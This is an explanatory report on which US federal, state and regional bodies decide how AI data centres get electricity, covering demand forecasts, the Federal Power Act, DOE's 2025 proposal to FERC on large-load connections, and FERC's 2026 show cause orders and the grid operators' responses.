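# Who is responsible for powering AI in the US federal government

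## How authority over electricity and AI computing is divided

Artificial-intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, buildings full of servers that need electricity for their chips and for cooling. In the United States, several federal agencies, the states, regional grid operators, utilities and local governments share authority over how a data centre gets its electricity, and no federal body oversees the whole process. Congress and the states created most of this authority long before AI became a large user of electricity, when a utility usually owned its own power plants and lines and sold to everyone in its territory. Regulators now apply the same rules to technology companies that want as much electricity as a small city within three years.

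### Demand and the time needed to meet it

Data centres used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity consumption, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a research centre that the Department of Energy (DOE) supports. Its estimates start from the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship, multiply that by the power each draws, and add storage, networking and cooling. The central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US consumption. Setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value at once gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Among the assumptions varied one at a time, how hard AI servers work when they answer users' requests had the largest effect. Somewhat higher utilisation and idle power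 raised the 2030 figure to 782 TWh.

The percentages also depend on a forecast of everyone else's demand. Smith and her colleagues took the 2030 total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. That total implies that demand outside data centres will grow by 24% in six years. Near-term growth looks slower. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistical agency, expects total consumption to rise from 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. If other customers' demand grows more slowly than NERC expects, the same data centre consumption will make up more than 11.8% of the total.

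Other forecasts are broadly similar. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% above the institute's earlier one. The share is much higher in Virginia, where the institute puts it at 25% today and 41% to 59% by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

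Utilities and grid operators, however, plan in gigawatts (GW), because they must build for the highest demand at any moment, not the yearly total. Smith and colleagues convert their 649 TWh into about 148 GW of grid connections by assuming that data centres use, on average, half the capacity they ask for. BloombergNEF, a research firm, projects data-centre demand of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The two 2030 figures may not measure the same thing, and neither is the amount of new generation required.

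Several analysts think the demand forecasts are too high. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for Congress by its own nonpartisan research service, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. It also reports that many grid operators lowered their forecasts for summer 2026 because large loads (single customers with very high demand) were connecting more slowly than planned. NERC still expected peak demand to be 11 GW higher than the summer before. State politics also affects the forecasts. After the governor of Texas ordered a pause on new data centres on 3 August 2026, EIA cut its forecast of Texas load growth in 2027 from 14% to 6%, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido de consumo* (2026).

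Timing is the harder problem. Large technology companies were asking utilities for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) with lead times of one to three years, Biden administration officials wrote in the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025). A new transmission line took four years on average, and power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically spent five years between requesting a grid connection and producing power. Federal regulators have since changed the process for studying new plants, but Lawson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that grid infrastructure still typically takes several years longer to build than a data centre. Where permits and turbines are available, a gas-fired plant can be built in one to three years, about as long as the companies are willing to wait. Much of the mismatch comes from studies, permits and power lines, which depend on decisions by public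 bodies.

### Who decides for one 300 MW data centre

If a company built a 300 MW data centre on private land and the site used half its connection capacity on average, it would consume about 1.3 TWh a year, roughly as much as 120,000 homes.

The company first needs land with the right zoning, which the county or city decides. The federal government does not expressly regulate AI data centres and gets involved at this stage only for particular reasons. For example, if construction would affect protected wetlands, the Army Corps of Engineers must issue a Clean Water Act permit, a process the White House estimated at one and a half to two years. A state can also block a project at this stage. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres, by suspending its own environmental permits for up to a year.

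Most data centre developers prefer to buy electricity from the local utility, which holds a state-granted monopoly in its territory and must serve customers there on terms the state regulator approves. Some sign a contract with a distant power plant instead, but they still need a grid connection because the plant delivers its output to the grid and the data centre draws from the grid.

Before connecting a customer of this size, the utility studies whether the system can meet the extra demand in the few hours of the year when it is under most strain, usually on hot summer afternoons and cold winter nights. In regions with a grid operator (an independent body that runs the transmission system and power markets), the operator's planners may take part. If the study finds a risk, the customer waits for new lines or plants. Some developers must wait as long as seven years, according to *Large Load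 Reform*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has set standard terms for connecting power plants since 2003. Connecting large customers has traditionally been a state matter, but DOE asked FERC to take it up in October 2025, and the extent of FERC's authority remains in dispute. If the study shows that the area needs a new transmission line, its route usually needs state approval.

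A data-centre company may build its own power plant on site rather than wait for a grid connection. About a quarter of planned data-centre capacity relies on such a plant, but only 2.2% of the announced on-site capacity was running by mid-2026, according to an industry database that Lawson and colleagues cite. States largely decide where a power plant goes and what kind it is. A plant that also sends power to the grid needs its own interconnection study. The federal role is smaller still for a plant with no link to the grid, and a bill in Congress, the DATA Act, would exempt such suppliers from the Federal Power Act. Lawyers at McGuireWoods point out that the bill would not give developers a federal right to set up these private utilities, so state law would still have to allow them. An off-grid developer must also pay for its own spare generators, since it cannot draw backup power from the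 grid.

Gas turbines and engines need an air permit under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules and issues guidance on when construction may begin, but a state or local agency often issues the permit under delegated federal authority. Going off-grid does not remove the permit requirement, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Data Center Power* (2026).

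Nuclear power is the only option for which a federal agency issues the decisive permit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license both the construction and the operation of a commercial reactor. In March 2026 it gave TerraPower, a reactor company, a construction permit for a plant in Wyoming. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes the permit as the first the NRC has issued for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water. The state still decides whether a reactor may be built on the chosen site.

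Finally, the state utility commission sets the retail rate, which determines how new grid costs are split between the data centre and households. Several commissions have created separate rate classes for large loads for this reason. State commissions do not control the whole bill, because it includes transmission charges that FERC has approved.

Many of these approvals can proceed at the same time, but the company alone has to collect them all. It must also choose a site without some of the relevant information. The White House assessment noted that utilities and grid operators treat data about weak points in their systems as sensitive and do not readily share it. A company may therefore buy land and win the zoning vote before it learns that the nearest substation has no spare capacity.

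### The split in the Federal Power Act

Authority changes hands so often between the land purchase and the first electricity bill mostly because of a statute Congress passed in 1935. In the early twentieth century, states granted utilities local monopolies and regulated their rates in return. That worked until utilities began selling power across state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could regulate the price of power that a company in one sold to a company in the other, which left such sales without a regulator. The 1935 statute filled the gap by giving a federal commission, the predecessor of FERC, authority over interstate transmission of electricity and over wholesale sales, meaning sales of power for resale.

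Congress left the rest to the states, which regulate retail sales to final users, local distribution, utilities' duty to serve their customers, and the location and type of power plants. Lawyers at Pillsbury call the result "cooperative federalism". One exception on siting is FERC's conditional "backstop" power to approve certain interstate transmission lines, as explained in JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*.

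Federal and state governments regulate the same electricity at different points on its way to the customer. FERC regulates the wholesale price at which a plant sells its output to a utility and the rate for carrying it over high-voltage lines. The state commission regulates the utility's delivery over local wires and its sale to the customer. This boundary causes little trouble for a house, which sits at the end of a low-voltage local line. But a 300 MW data centre often connects directly to the high-voltage system, which FERC regulates, while buying power as a final user, which puts the sale under state authority. Congress had little reason in 1935 to consider whether such a connection counts as transmission or retail service. Laura Swett, who chairs FERC, has said she is prepared to push "right up to that edge" of the commission's jurisdiction, according to Camacho (2026), in *‘The absolute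 edge of precedent’*.

Authority also varies by region. Most of Texas has its own grid, which exchanges little power with neighbouring grids, so FERC has no authority over its rates and markets. The state regulates the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Grid operators cover much of the rest of the country, but in the Southeast, the Northwest and most of the Southwest, utilities plan and run their own systems. A developer in Georgia therefore deals mainly with one utility and one state commission, while a developer in Ohio also depends on PJM, the largest grid operator, which covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia.

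### The bodies and their powers

Eleven bodies, or types of body, hold the most important powers. The eleven include state commissions and grid operators because federal agencies can do little about electricity supply without them.

| Body | Power it holds | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Issues emergency orders to keep the grid running; proposes rules to FERC; lends money and funds grid projects; offers its own land | Federal Power Act, section 202(c); DOE Organization Act, section 403; loan and spending laws | Emergency orders are temporary; FERC decides on the rules DOE proposes |
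| FERC | Regulates interstate transmission, wholesale sales and grid operators' rules; approves reliability standards | Federal Power Act, chiefly sections 201, 205, 206 and 215 | No authority over retail sales, local distribution or most siting; no authority over rates in most of Texas |
| NERC | Writes and enforces reliability standards; issues alerts | Federal Power Act, section 215 | Needs FERC's approval for its standards; cannot order new plants or lines |
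| NRC | Licenses the construction and operation of reactors | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Does not decide where power is needed or who pays for it |
| EPA | Sets air-pollution rules and guides permitting | Clean Air Act | State and local agencies issue most permits |
| Interior | Approves power plants and lines on public land | Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 | Land it manages |
| Defense | Leases military land for data centres and power plants | Military leasing law (10 U.S.C. 2667) | Land it controls |
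| Commerce | Controls exports of advanced chips; subsidises chip factories | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | No authority over electricity |
| White House | Directs executive departments; convenes agencies and companies | The president's constitutional powers; executive orders | Cannot rewrite the Federal Power Act or set retail rates |
| Grid operators | Run the transmission system and power markets; study new connections | Rules that FERC approves (in ERCOT's case, Texas law) | Do not build power plants; do not set retail rates |
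| State commissions | Set retail rates; regulate local distribution; in many states approve plants and lines | State utility law | One state's utilities only; FERC's transmission rates generally pass into retail bills |

None of the federal agencies on the list has general authority to order a private company to build a power plant. DOE comes closest because it can help finance one. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which it says will add more than 16 GW of dependable supply. But states regulate these utilities, and state commissions decide which of their costs customers must repay. In regions where generators compete, a grid operator can offer higher prices for power to attract investment, but investors decide whether and when to build.

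The White House has used persuasion where it lacked authority. Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, seven technology companies promised to supply or pay for the power their data centres need. DOE says the pledge "requires" companies to act, but it has no enforcement mechanism, and the companies' obligations depend on the rates and contracts that states and utilities adopt.

Congress could change how federal authority is divided, but its own structure makes that awkward. According to lawyers at Thompson Coburn, the committees with jurisdiction over parts of data-centre policy include House Energy and Commerce, House Science, Space and Technology, and Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation, while other members control the budgets. Congress did pass a permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It changes environmental reviews and calls on federal regulators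 to make new data centres plan to pay for their added demand or supply their own power, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

### What an owner would need

Many bodies work on powering AI, but it is harder to find one that is responsible for it. A body is responsible if it has a mandate for the whole problem, the power to decide, the information and money to act, and accountability for the result.

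A mandate means a legal duty to see that data centres get enough power in time, without making other customers' supply unreliable or their bills unfair. FERC's main duty on rates is to keep them just and reasonable, and NERC's duty concerns reliability, so each covers only part of this mandate. A presidential order can make the whole problem a priority, but the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI (Bland and Hooshidary 2026, *Power Play*).

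A body has decision power if it can settle a matter even when other agencies disagree. DOE has this power during a grid emergency, but not when it proposes a rule to FERC, because the commissioners may adopt a different rule or none.

An owner would also have to know where companies actually intend to build, how much power they will draw, and how much spare capacity the grid has at each site. Companies and utilities guard this information, which includes building plans and system data. Lawson and colleagues note that comprehensive figures on electricity consumption are not available even for data centres already in operation.

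The test of money is whether a body can pay for lines, plants and studies, or decide who else will. State commissions have very small budgets compared with DOE's loan office, but they decide what millions of customers pay for electricity, so they may be stronger than any federal department on this test.

Accountability is the hardest to determine. Each agency can explain its own step in court or before a legislature, but it is unclear whether anyone must answer for the delay when every step was lawful and the electricity still came four years late. Residents can vote out a governor over high bills, but part of the increase may come from a wholesale market that the governor does not control.

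The NRC passes all five tests, but in a much smaller field. Congress made it responsible for all civilian reactor safety. It can refuse a licence and demand whatever data it needs from an applicant, and industry fees pay for most of its work. If a reactor it licensed proved unsafe, Congress would know which agency to question. The NRC is not responsible for electricity supply, so a region could run short of power even if the NRC did its job perfectly.

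White House coordinating bodies can convene agencies and set priorities among them, but they cannot make the agencies' decisions, even when they sit close to the president. The Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, which the Biden White House set up in 2024, offered companies guidance on critical projects but could not grant permits that the law assigned to someone else. Under Trump, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council has worked with DOE and mid-Atlantic governors to urge, rather than order, PJM to make power cheaper and more reliable for households. A coordinator can still speed up projects without any new legal power, and may save a year by getting agencies to conduct their reviews at the same time instead of one after another.

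The five tests do not show whether the country would do better with someone in charge. Divided authority lets a state refuse or delay a project that federal officials want. New York and Texas both used that power in the summer of 2026, under governors of different parties and for partly different reasons. Supporters of faster building see such pauses as a drawback of having no one in charge, while people worried about their bills or the local grid may see them as the reason to keep authority divided.

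## The Energy Department's request that FERC take charge of large connections

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to decide whether connecting a large customer to the high-voltage grid is a federal or state matter, a question Congress left open in 1935. He sent the commissioners a proposal under which FERC would set the terms for connecting loads above 20 MW, and he asked them to finish by 30 April 2026. On 18 June the commissioners declined to claim the authority Wright had urged on them and instead told six grid operators to justify their rules on large loads or propose new ones. The operators filed their proposals in November.

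### A power to propose

Wright used section 403 of the DOE Organization Act, the 1977 law that created both DOE and FERC. Congress placed FERC inside the department but let its commissioners decide cases independently, although the White House has claimed more control over independent agencies since 2025. Under section 403, the Secretary may propose a rule on any matter within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable time limit. FERC must then consider the proposal and take final action on it. *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the authority as "seldom-used."

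FERC can take final action without agreeing to the Secretary's proposal, because the same subsection gives it exclusive jurisdiction over any proposal the Secretary makes. Wright left out that clause when he quoted the subsection in a footnote to his letter, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). In another footnote, he cited DOE's view that such a proposal is not a final agency action and therefore needs no environmental review.

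The Secretary can propose rules under section 403, but FERC does not have to adopt them. In 2017 then-Energy Secretary Rick Perry used the section to propose that FERC guarantee the costs of power plants with 90 days of fuel on site, chiefly coal and nuclear plants. FERC unanimously rejected the plan in January 2018, although President Trump had appointed four of the five commissioners, and instead asked grid operators for information on resilience.

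The deadline has little force either, because section 403 sets no penalty for missing it. On 16 April 2026, two weeks before Wright's date, FERC announced that it would act by the end of June (Holland & Knight, *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June*, 2026). The commissioners agreed with Wright that reform was urgent. DOE had put the subject at the top of FERC's agenda, which was roughly the limit of its legal power.

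### What Wright proposed

The proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which agencies use to gather comments before they draft a rule. FERC would normally follow it with a proposed rule, another round of comments and a final rule, so six months was very little time.

Wright set out 14 principles for FERC to build on. They covered new retail loads above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission lines under FERC's jurisdiction, according to K&L Gates' *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025). FERC's standard rules for large generators also start at 20 MW. States would keep responsibility for smaller customers and those on local distribution lines, and most of Texas would not be covered.

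Several principles dealt with the queue. Applicants would pay study deposits, show that their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing. These conditions matter because a company can ask several utilities to serve the same data centre, and each utility has to study the request. Grid planners would study large loads together with power plants. DOE reasoned that a data centre next to a new plant could reduce the grid upgrades that either would need alone. A customer that agreed to curtailment (an ordered cut in its electricity use) could get a faster study.

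Under other principles, large loads would pay the full cost of the network upgrades that their connections required, and they could choose to build some of the facilities themselves. FERC would also arrange a transition for projects already under study. Together, the principles would have given the 300 MW data centre in the previous section one federal procedure and one standard contract for its connection, in place of whatever its local utility used. The state would still have decided the data centre's retail rate and site.

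FERC's *Notice Inviting Comments* (2025) at first gave the public 18 days to comment, and many comments arrived about a week after that deadline. Staff eventually read more than 3,500 pages. Technology companies, power producers and many others asked for clearer and more consistent rules. City-owned utilities and cooperatives buy transmission service from larger utilities and share the cost of the network, so they worried about paying for lines built for data centres that never open.

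PJM would have had to run the new process in its region. In comments to FERC, PJM (2025) predicted that the process would bring costs, complexities and claims of delay, which would probably frustrate DOE's aim of connecting large loads sooner. It also asked FERC to keep local utilities in the studies because they own the equipment and know it best.

### The case for federal authority

Wright conceded in his letter that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections," so he needed a legal argument that it had always had the authority to do so.

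The department's legal argument starts from FERC's largely undisputed authority over interstate transmission under the Federal Power Act. Electricity on a high-voltage line mixes with electricity from other states, so courts treat almost all such lines outside Texas, Alaska and Hawaii as interstate.

The more important premise is that connecting to the transmission system is part of transmission. FERC took this view of power plants in 2003, when it issued Order No. 2003. In 1996 it had ordered utilities to carry other companies' electricity on the same terms as their own, but a utility could still keep a competitor off its lines by delaying the connection for years or overcharging for it. The 2003 order set a standard procedure and a standard contract for connecting generators above 20 MW. FERC reasoned that a plant cannot use the transmission system without a connection, so the terms of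 the connection are terms of transmission service. State commissions sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order in 2007.

DOE extended this reasoning from power plants to customers. A generator supplies power and a data centre uses it, but both may need new substations and stronger lines, and a utility can treat either unfairly. For example, if a state lets customers choose their supplier, a utility affiliated with one supplier has a reason to delay connecting a data centre that wants to buy from another. The law firm Bracewell (2025) also traced the proposal to FERC's earlier work on standard terms for generators.

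Finally, DOE distinguished connecting a large customer to the grid from selling it power. FERC would regulate connection studies, connection contracts and the cost of upgrades, while the states would keep authority over retail sales and the siting of plants. DOE also claimed that any contrary view would conflict with the core purposes of the Federal Power Act, according to Mondaq's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2025).

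DOE's strongest precedent on this point is the Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. FERC* (2002). New York had challenged the 1996 order because FERC applied it to retail customers who bought their electricity from one company and its delivery from another. The state argued that it had the authority to regulate sales to final users, including the delivery. The Court disagreed because Congress had limited FERC's authority over sales to wholesale sales but had put no such limit on transmission. FERC could therefore regulate the transmission of electricity to a retail customer even though it could not regulate the sale.

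### The objection that a data centre is a retail customer

State commissions objected through a resolution of their national association, and so did Mark Christie, a former Virginia regulator who chaired FERC until August 2025. They argued that a data centre is a retail customer because it uses the electricity itself and does not resell it. Connecting one is part of a utility's duty to serve, which states have enforced since before there was a federal power regulator. In their view, the voltage of the line makes no difference. Steel mills and aluminium smelters have connected to transmission lines under state rules for decades, and Congress never changed that.

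This objection weakens the analogy with generators. A plant covered by Order No. 2003 typically connects to sell power at wholesale, and FERC already regulates that sale. FERC has left the connection to the states when a small independent plant sells all its output to the local utility under a 1978 federal law, even if the plant is on a transmission line. The purpose of a connection has therefore mattered in the past, and a data centre connects to buy power at retail.

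*New York v. FERC* also partly supports the states. Enron, an energy trader, had asked the Court to make FERC regulate the transmission part of every retail sale, including those in which a customer pays one utility a single price for power and delivery. FERC had declined to regulate transmission in those single-price sales, and the Court accepted that choice without deciding whether FERC had the authority to regulate it. Most customers in the Southeast still buy power and delivery together at a single price. DOE's case is therefore stronger in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, where customers can choose a supplier, than in Georgia.

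Supporters of federal authority can reply that the proposal did not regulate the sale in either kind of state. They can also rely on *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (*EPSA*, 2016). FERC had required grid operators to pay large customers for using less power when wholesale prices were high, a practice known as demand response. Power producers argued that this interfered with retail sales. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it governed a practice that directly affects wholesale rates and did not set any retail rate. The Court accepted that a federal rule can be lawful even if it has large effects on the retail market. A 300 MW data centre that connects in a region short of supply plainly affects wholesale prices.

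The states can cite the same decision in reply, because under it FERC may not regulate retail sales, however strongly they affect wholesale prices. The Court also noted that the rule let state regulators keep their customers out of the scheme, and DOE's proposal offered states no similar right to opt out.

In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Maryland programme to get a new gas plant built. Maryland had utilities sign a contract that guaranteed the plant a fixed price, whatever it earned in PJM's market. The Court held that this in effect replaced a wholesale rate that FERC had approved. States could still encourage new plants in ways that did not depend on the price in the federal market. If connecting a data centre counted as transmission, a state that set its own conditions for the connection might face a similar challenge, even if it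 kept control of the retail sale.

None of these cases involved a customer's own connection. A court would have to decide whether that connection is part of transmission, as DOE argued, or part of the retail sale, as the states argued. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so FERC's reading would have no special advantage. Litigation over a new national rule could have lasted years, leaving developers unsure which procedure to follow.

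### FERC's earlier order on co-location

FERC had already dealt with part of the problem in PJM, where it had a stronger legal basis to act. The case concerned co-location, in which a data centre connects on the power plant's side of the plant's grid connection. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, complained that PJM had no clear rules for this. It argued that the lack of clear rules impeded competition for large customers and led to inconsistent treatment across the region, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*.

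On 20 February 2025 FERC issued a show cause order, which requires a company or grid operator to defend its rules or propose changes. On 18 December it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable. PJM had to explain how a plant owner could set up a co-location arrangement and had to offer services for customers who were willing to limit their use of the grid. There were three new options:

- an interim service that PJM can interrupt until it finishes the upgrades needed for normal service;
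- a firm service up to an agreed maximum, for a customer that gets the rest of its power from the neighbouring plant;
- a service up to an agreed maximum that PJM can interrupt.

FERC concluded that it could require these rules without infringing state authority, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. The generator's connection and the transmission service were already under federal jurisdiction. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the result but called the order a first step in reforms needed across the country, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

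### The six orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the five commissioners voted unanimously to issue show cause orders to all six grid operators under their jurisdiction. The six are PJM, the Midcontinent operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), and the operators for New York (NYISO), New England (ISO-NE) and California (CAISO). The commissioners did not issue the national rule that many in the industry had expected. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) called this a significant departure from FERC's usual reliance on broad rules.

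FERC relied on a preliminary finding that the operators' tariffs, the published rules and prices for using their grids, appeared unjust and unreasonable. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (FERC, 2026), which covers PJM, cites a forecast that the region's peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centres. It also cites a cooperative's claim that about 10 GW of growth in one Virginia utility's zone had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

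Each operator had to address five issues:

- how customers apply for transmission service for a large load, and how the operator studies the request;
- how to show what upgrades cost and keep those costs from shifting to other customers;
- how to treat co-located data centres and those with their own generation;
- what services to offer large loads that can reduce their use;
- how to study power plants that would serve a large load nearby.

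The commissioners suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. DOE had proposed a 20 MW threshold. The commissioners also asked operators to consider alternative transmission technologies, which CSIS notes may provide service sooner or more cheaply than conventional upgrades. Customers with existing contracts would keep them.

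FERC dealt with the jurisdiction problem mainly by regulating the transmission service that utilities buy for data centres, which it can do without claiming power over the data centres' own connections. The PJM order refers throughout to "Eligible Customers" who take transmission service "on behalf of large loads". The eligible customer is usually the utility or other supplier that serves the data centre. A data centre qualifies only if it buys transmission separately, under a state requirement or a voluntary offer by the line's owner. Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators* reported that the commissioners had declined to assert federal jurisdiction over the connection process. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), energy analysts said the choice shielded FERC, for now, from litigation about the reach of its authority.

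States kept control of retail service, retail rates and the location of data centres. They also decide who may legally supply a large customer, even a co-located one (Steptoe, *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*). But a dispute over a connection can still reach FERC. By August 2026 Microsoft was in a dispute over the terms for serving its planned data centres in Wisconsin, according to FERC filings reported by Howland (2026) of the trade publication Utility Dive.

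FERC presented its orders as advancing Wright's proposal, and they kept parts of it, including the joint study of plants and loads and the emphasis on making large customers pay. The main change was who would write the rules. The orders themselves did not change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). FERC said in its announcement that the operators differed too much in market design and geography for a single solution.

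FERC also asked each operator to report within 30 days on how it would ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. This was the most direct question anyone asked the operators about supply, but FERC required only a report.

### What the grid operators proposed

The operators' original deadline was 17 August, but FERC extended it by three months. ISO-NE filed on 13 November, four others on 16 November, and SPP on 18 and 19 November, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

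The operators filed under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets them write the rule and leaves FERC to decide whether it is just and reasonable. FERC must accept a reasonable proposal even if the commissioners would have preferred another. To impose its own rule, FERC must use section 206 and first show that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable. The June orders keep that option open. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns, calling this "a statement of duty", according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). FERC has already rejected one operator's proposal, a stopgap curtailment plan from PJM.

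The proposals use similar tools but would not produce a national standard, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). CAISO would keep local utilities in the lead and add an interim option for customers who can reduce their electricity use. The table compares the other five. The figures for MISO's fee and for the price triggers in the MISO, NYISO and ISO-NE rows come from Gayed, who credits Holland & Knight for the triggers.

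| Operator | Size threshold, deposits and entry conditions | Recovery of upgrade costs | Curtailment of flexible loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 50 MW or more at one location; registry of existing large loads | Transmission owners filed separate proposals | Must cut use within five minutes; suspension for 120 days after one failure, end of service after two |
| SPP | 50 MW, or 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less; $10,000 fee and $100,000 study deposit under rules FERC accepted in January 2026 | Region pays up to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is lower; customer pays the rest over up to 40 years | Cut to zero when the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour |
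| MISO | $250,000 application fee, not refundable | Standard recovery agreement; financial security; customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds the site | Cut at $100 per megawatt-hour |
| NYISO | 50 MW at one site or at sites close together | Rules for allocating costs; security agreements | Cut at $200 per megawatt-hour |
| ISO-NE | New power supply required for firm service | Recovery agreement with an exit fee; credit support; customer pays for its upgrades | Cut at $250 per megawatt-hour |

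SPP limits shared costs to $500,000 per MW and $25 million per project, so every data centre above 50 MW gets the same maximum. For a 300 MW site, other customers in the region would contribute at most about $83,000 per MW. A smaller factory on a lower-voltage line could receive six times as much per MW. The limit protects households when a data centre needs a very expensive connection, but the region may still pay for all of the upgrades if they cost less than $25 million.

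The price triggers apply to customers who accept interruptible service, usually to connect sooner. With a trigger of $25, a data centre in SPP would run on grid power only when electricity was cheap, and at other times would need batteries, generators or work it could postpone. With a trigger of $250, a data centre in New England would normally lose grid power only when the system was under strain. SPP offers this service only where the grid needs no upgrades. Customers waiting for upgrades can use a separate SPP interruptible service for up to seven years.

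SPP started before the other grid operators, and the commissioners praised its work in the June orders. It now wants FERC to pause the show cause case and then close it without imposing rules of its own. New England's condition for firm service covers power supply as well as wires, so a customer that wants guaranteed power must bring new supply with it. However, none of the six grid operators can ensure that someone offers that supply at a price the customer will pay.

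### PJM's joint study

PJM's proposal is the broadest of the six because it also addresses FERC's separate case on co-location. Its main element is a "Fast Energization Process" that would study power plants and large loads together in 12 months. PJM says studies now take about two years, according to *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

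Under the current rules, PJM's planners study a new power plant in three successive rounds and usually handle a new load through a separate process. Because the two processes use different assumptions, they can lead to unnecessary upgrades. For example, a developer might plan a 300 MW data centre a few miles from another company's planned 300 MW plant. Planners would have to find a way to bring 300 MW to the data centre in one study and a way to send 300 MW out from the plant in the other, and each may require a stronger line. If PJM studied the two together, planners could account for much of the power travelling only those few miles, and the system might need fewer upgrades.

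According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM proposes a screening window with two rounds of analysis, followed by one full study instead of three. It would keep a registry of existing loads of 50 MW or more and record how much each one uses. PJM would study any increase above that baseline, so a data centre that is already connected could no longer add a second building's worth of demand without a new study.

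The proposal would open the three services from the co-location case to any qualifying large load. It would also limit netting, in which a customer subtracts the output of its own generators from its grid use and pays for transmission only on the difference. A data centre with a 300 MW plant on site might appear to need almost no grid power, yet draw 300 MW if the plant failed. PJM would let a retail customer net at most 50 MW, with exemptions for some older contracts and for plants that also produce useful heat. On the same day, PJM filed separate rules on how large computing loads must ride through grid disturbances.

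PJM expects the joint study to show which upgrades data centres require, so that states and utilities can bill the companies directly. But PJM does not decide who pays. Its transmission owners proposed the cost rules for wholesale service, FERC must approve them, and state commissions will decide how the charges are passed on to households and data centres. The 2026 permitting law, signed two weeks after SPP completed its filings, gives FERC new pricing duties.

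The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined process might complicate connections and lead to longer delays. The concern is plausible because a change to one large project in a joint study can alter the results for others. PJM has yet to show that it can keep to 12 months. It asked FERC to rule within 120 days and wants some provisions to take effect on 16 March 2027. The first window for the new study would open only in late November 2027, because PJM must first get far enough through its current round of applications. If the study then takes a year, the first developers will have results near the end of 2028, more than three years after Wright's letter, and will still need the lines. PJM's spokesman, Jeff Shields, said that the factor its planners can influence is how quickly they study new projects.

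### The prediction that the approach will fail

Two consultants, Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, argued in September 2026 that FERC's approach "will likely not work", according to a summary of their article on Mondaq (2026). They thought FERC had chosen show cause orders to save time by avoiding the normal comment period for a new rule. Their first reason is that data centres are too new, too large and too risky for rules designed for the public interest. Utility regulation lets a company build for a whole community and recover the cost from everyone over decades. It is poorly suited to one private customer that may need hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment and might leave after ten years.

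The November filings address part of this criticism. MISO's financial security requirement and New England's exit fee are meant to keep other customers from paying if a data centre closes or never opens. No one will know whether the sums are large enough until a big project fails. The operators have also had to guess how long these customers will stay, because they have little history to go on.

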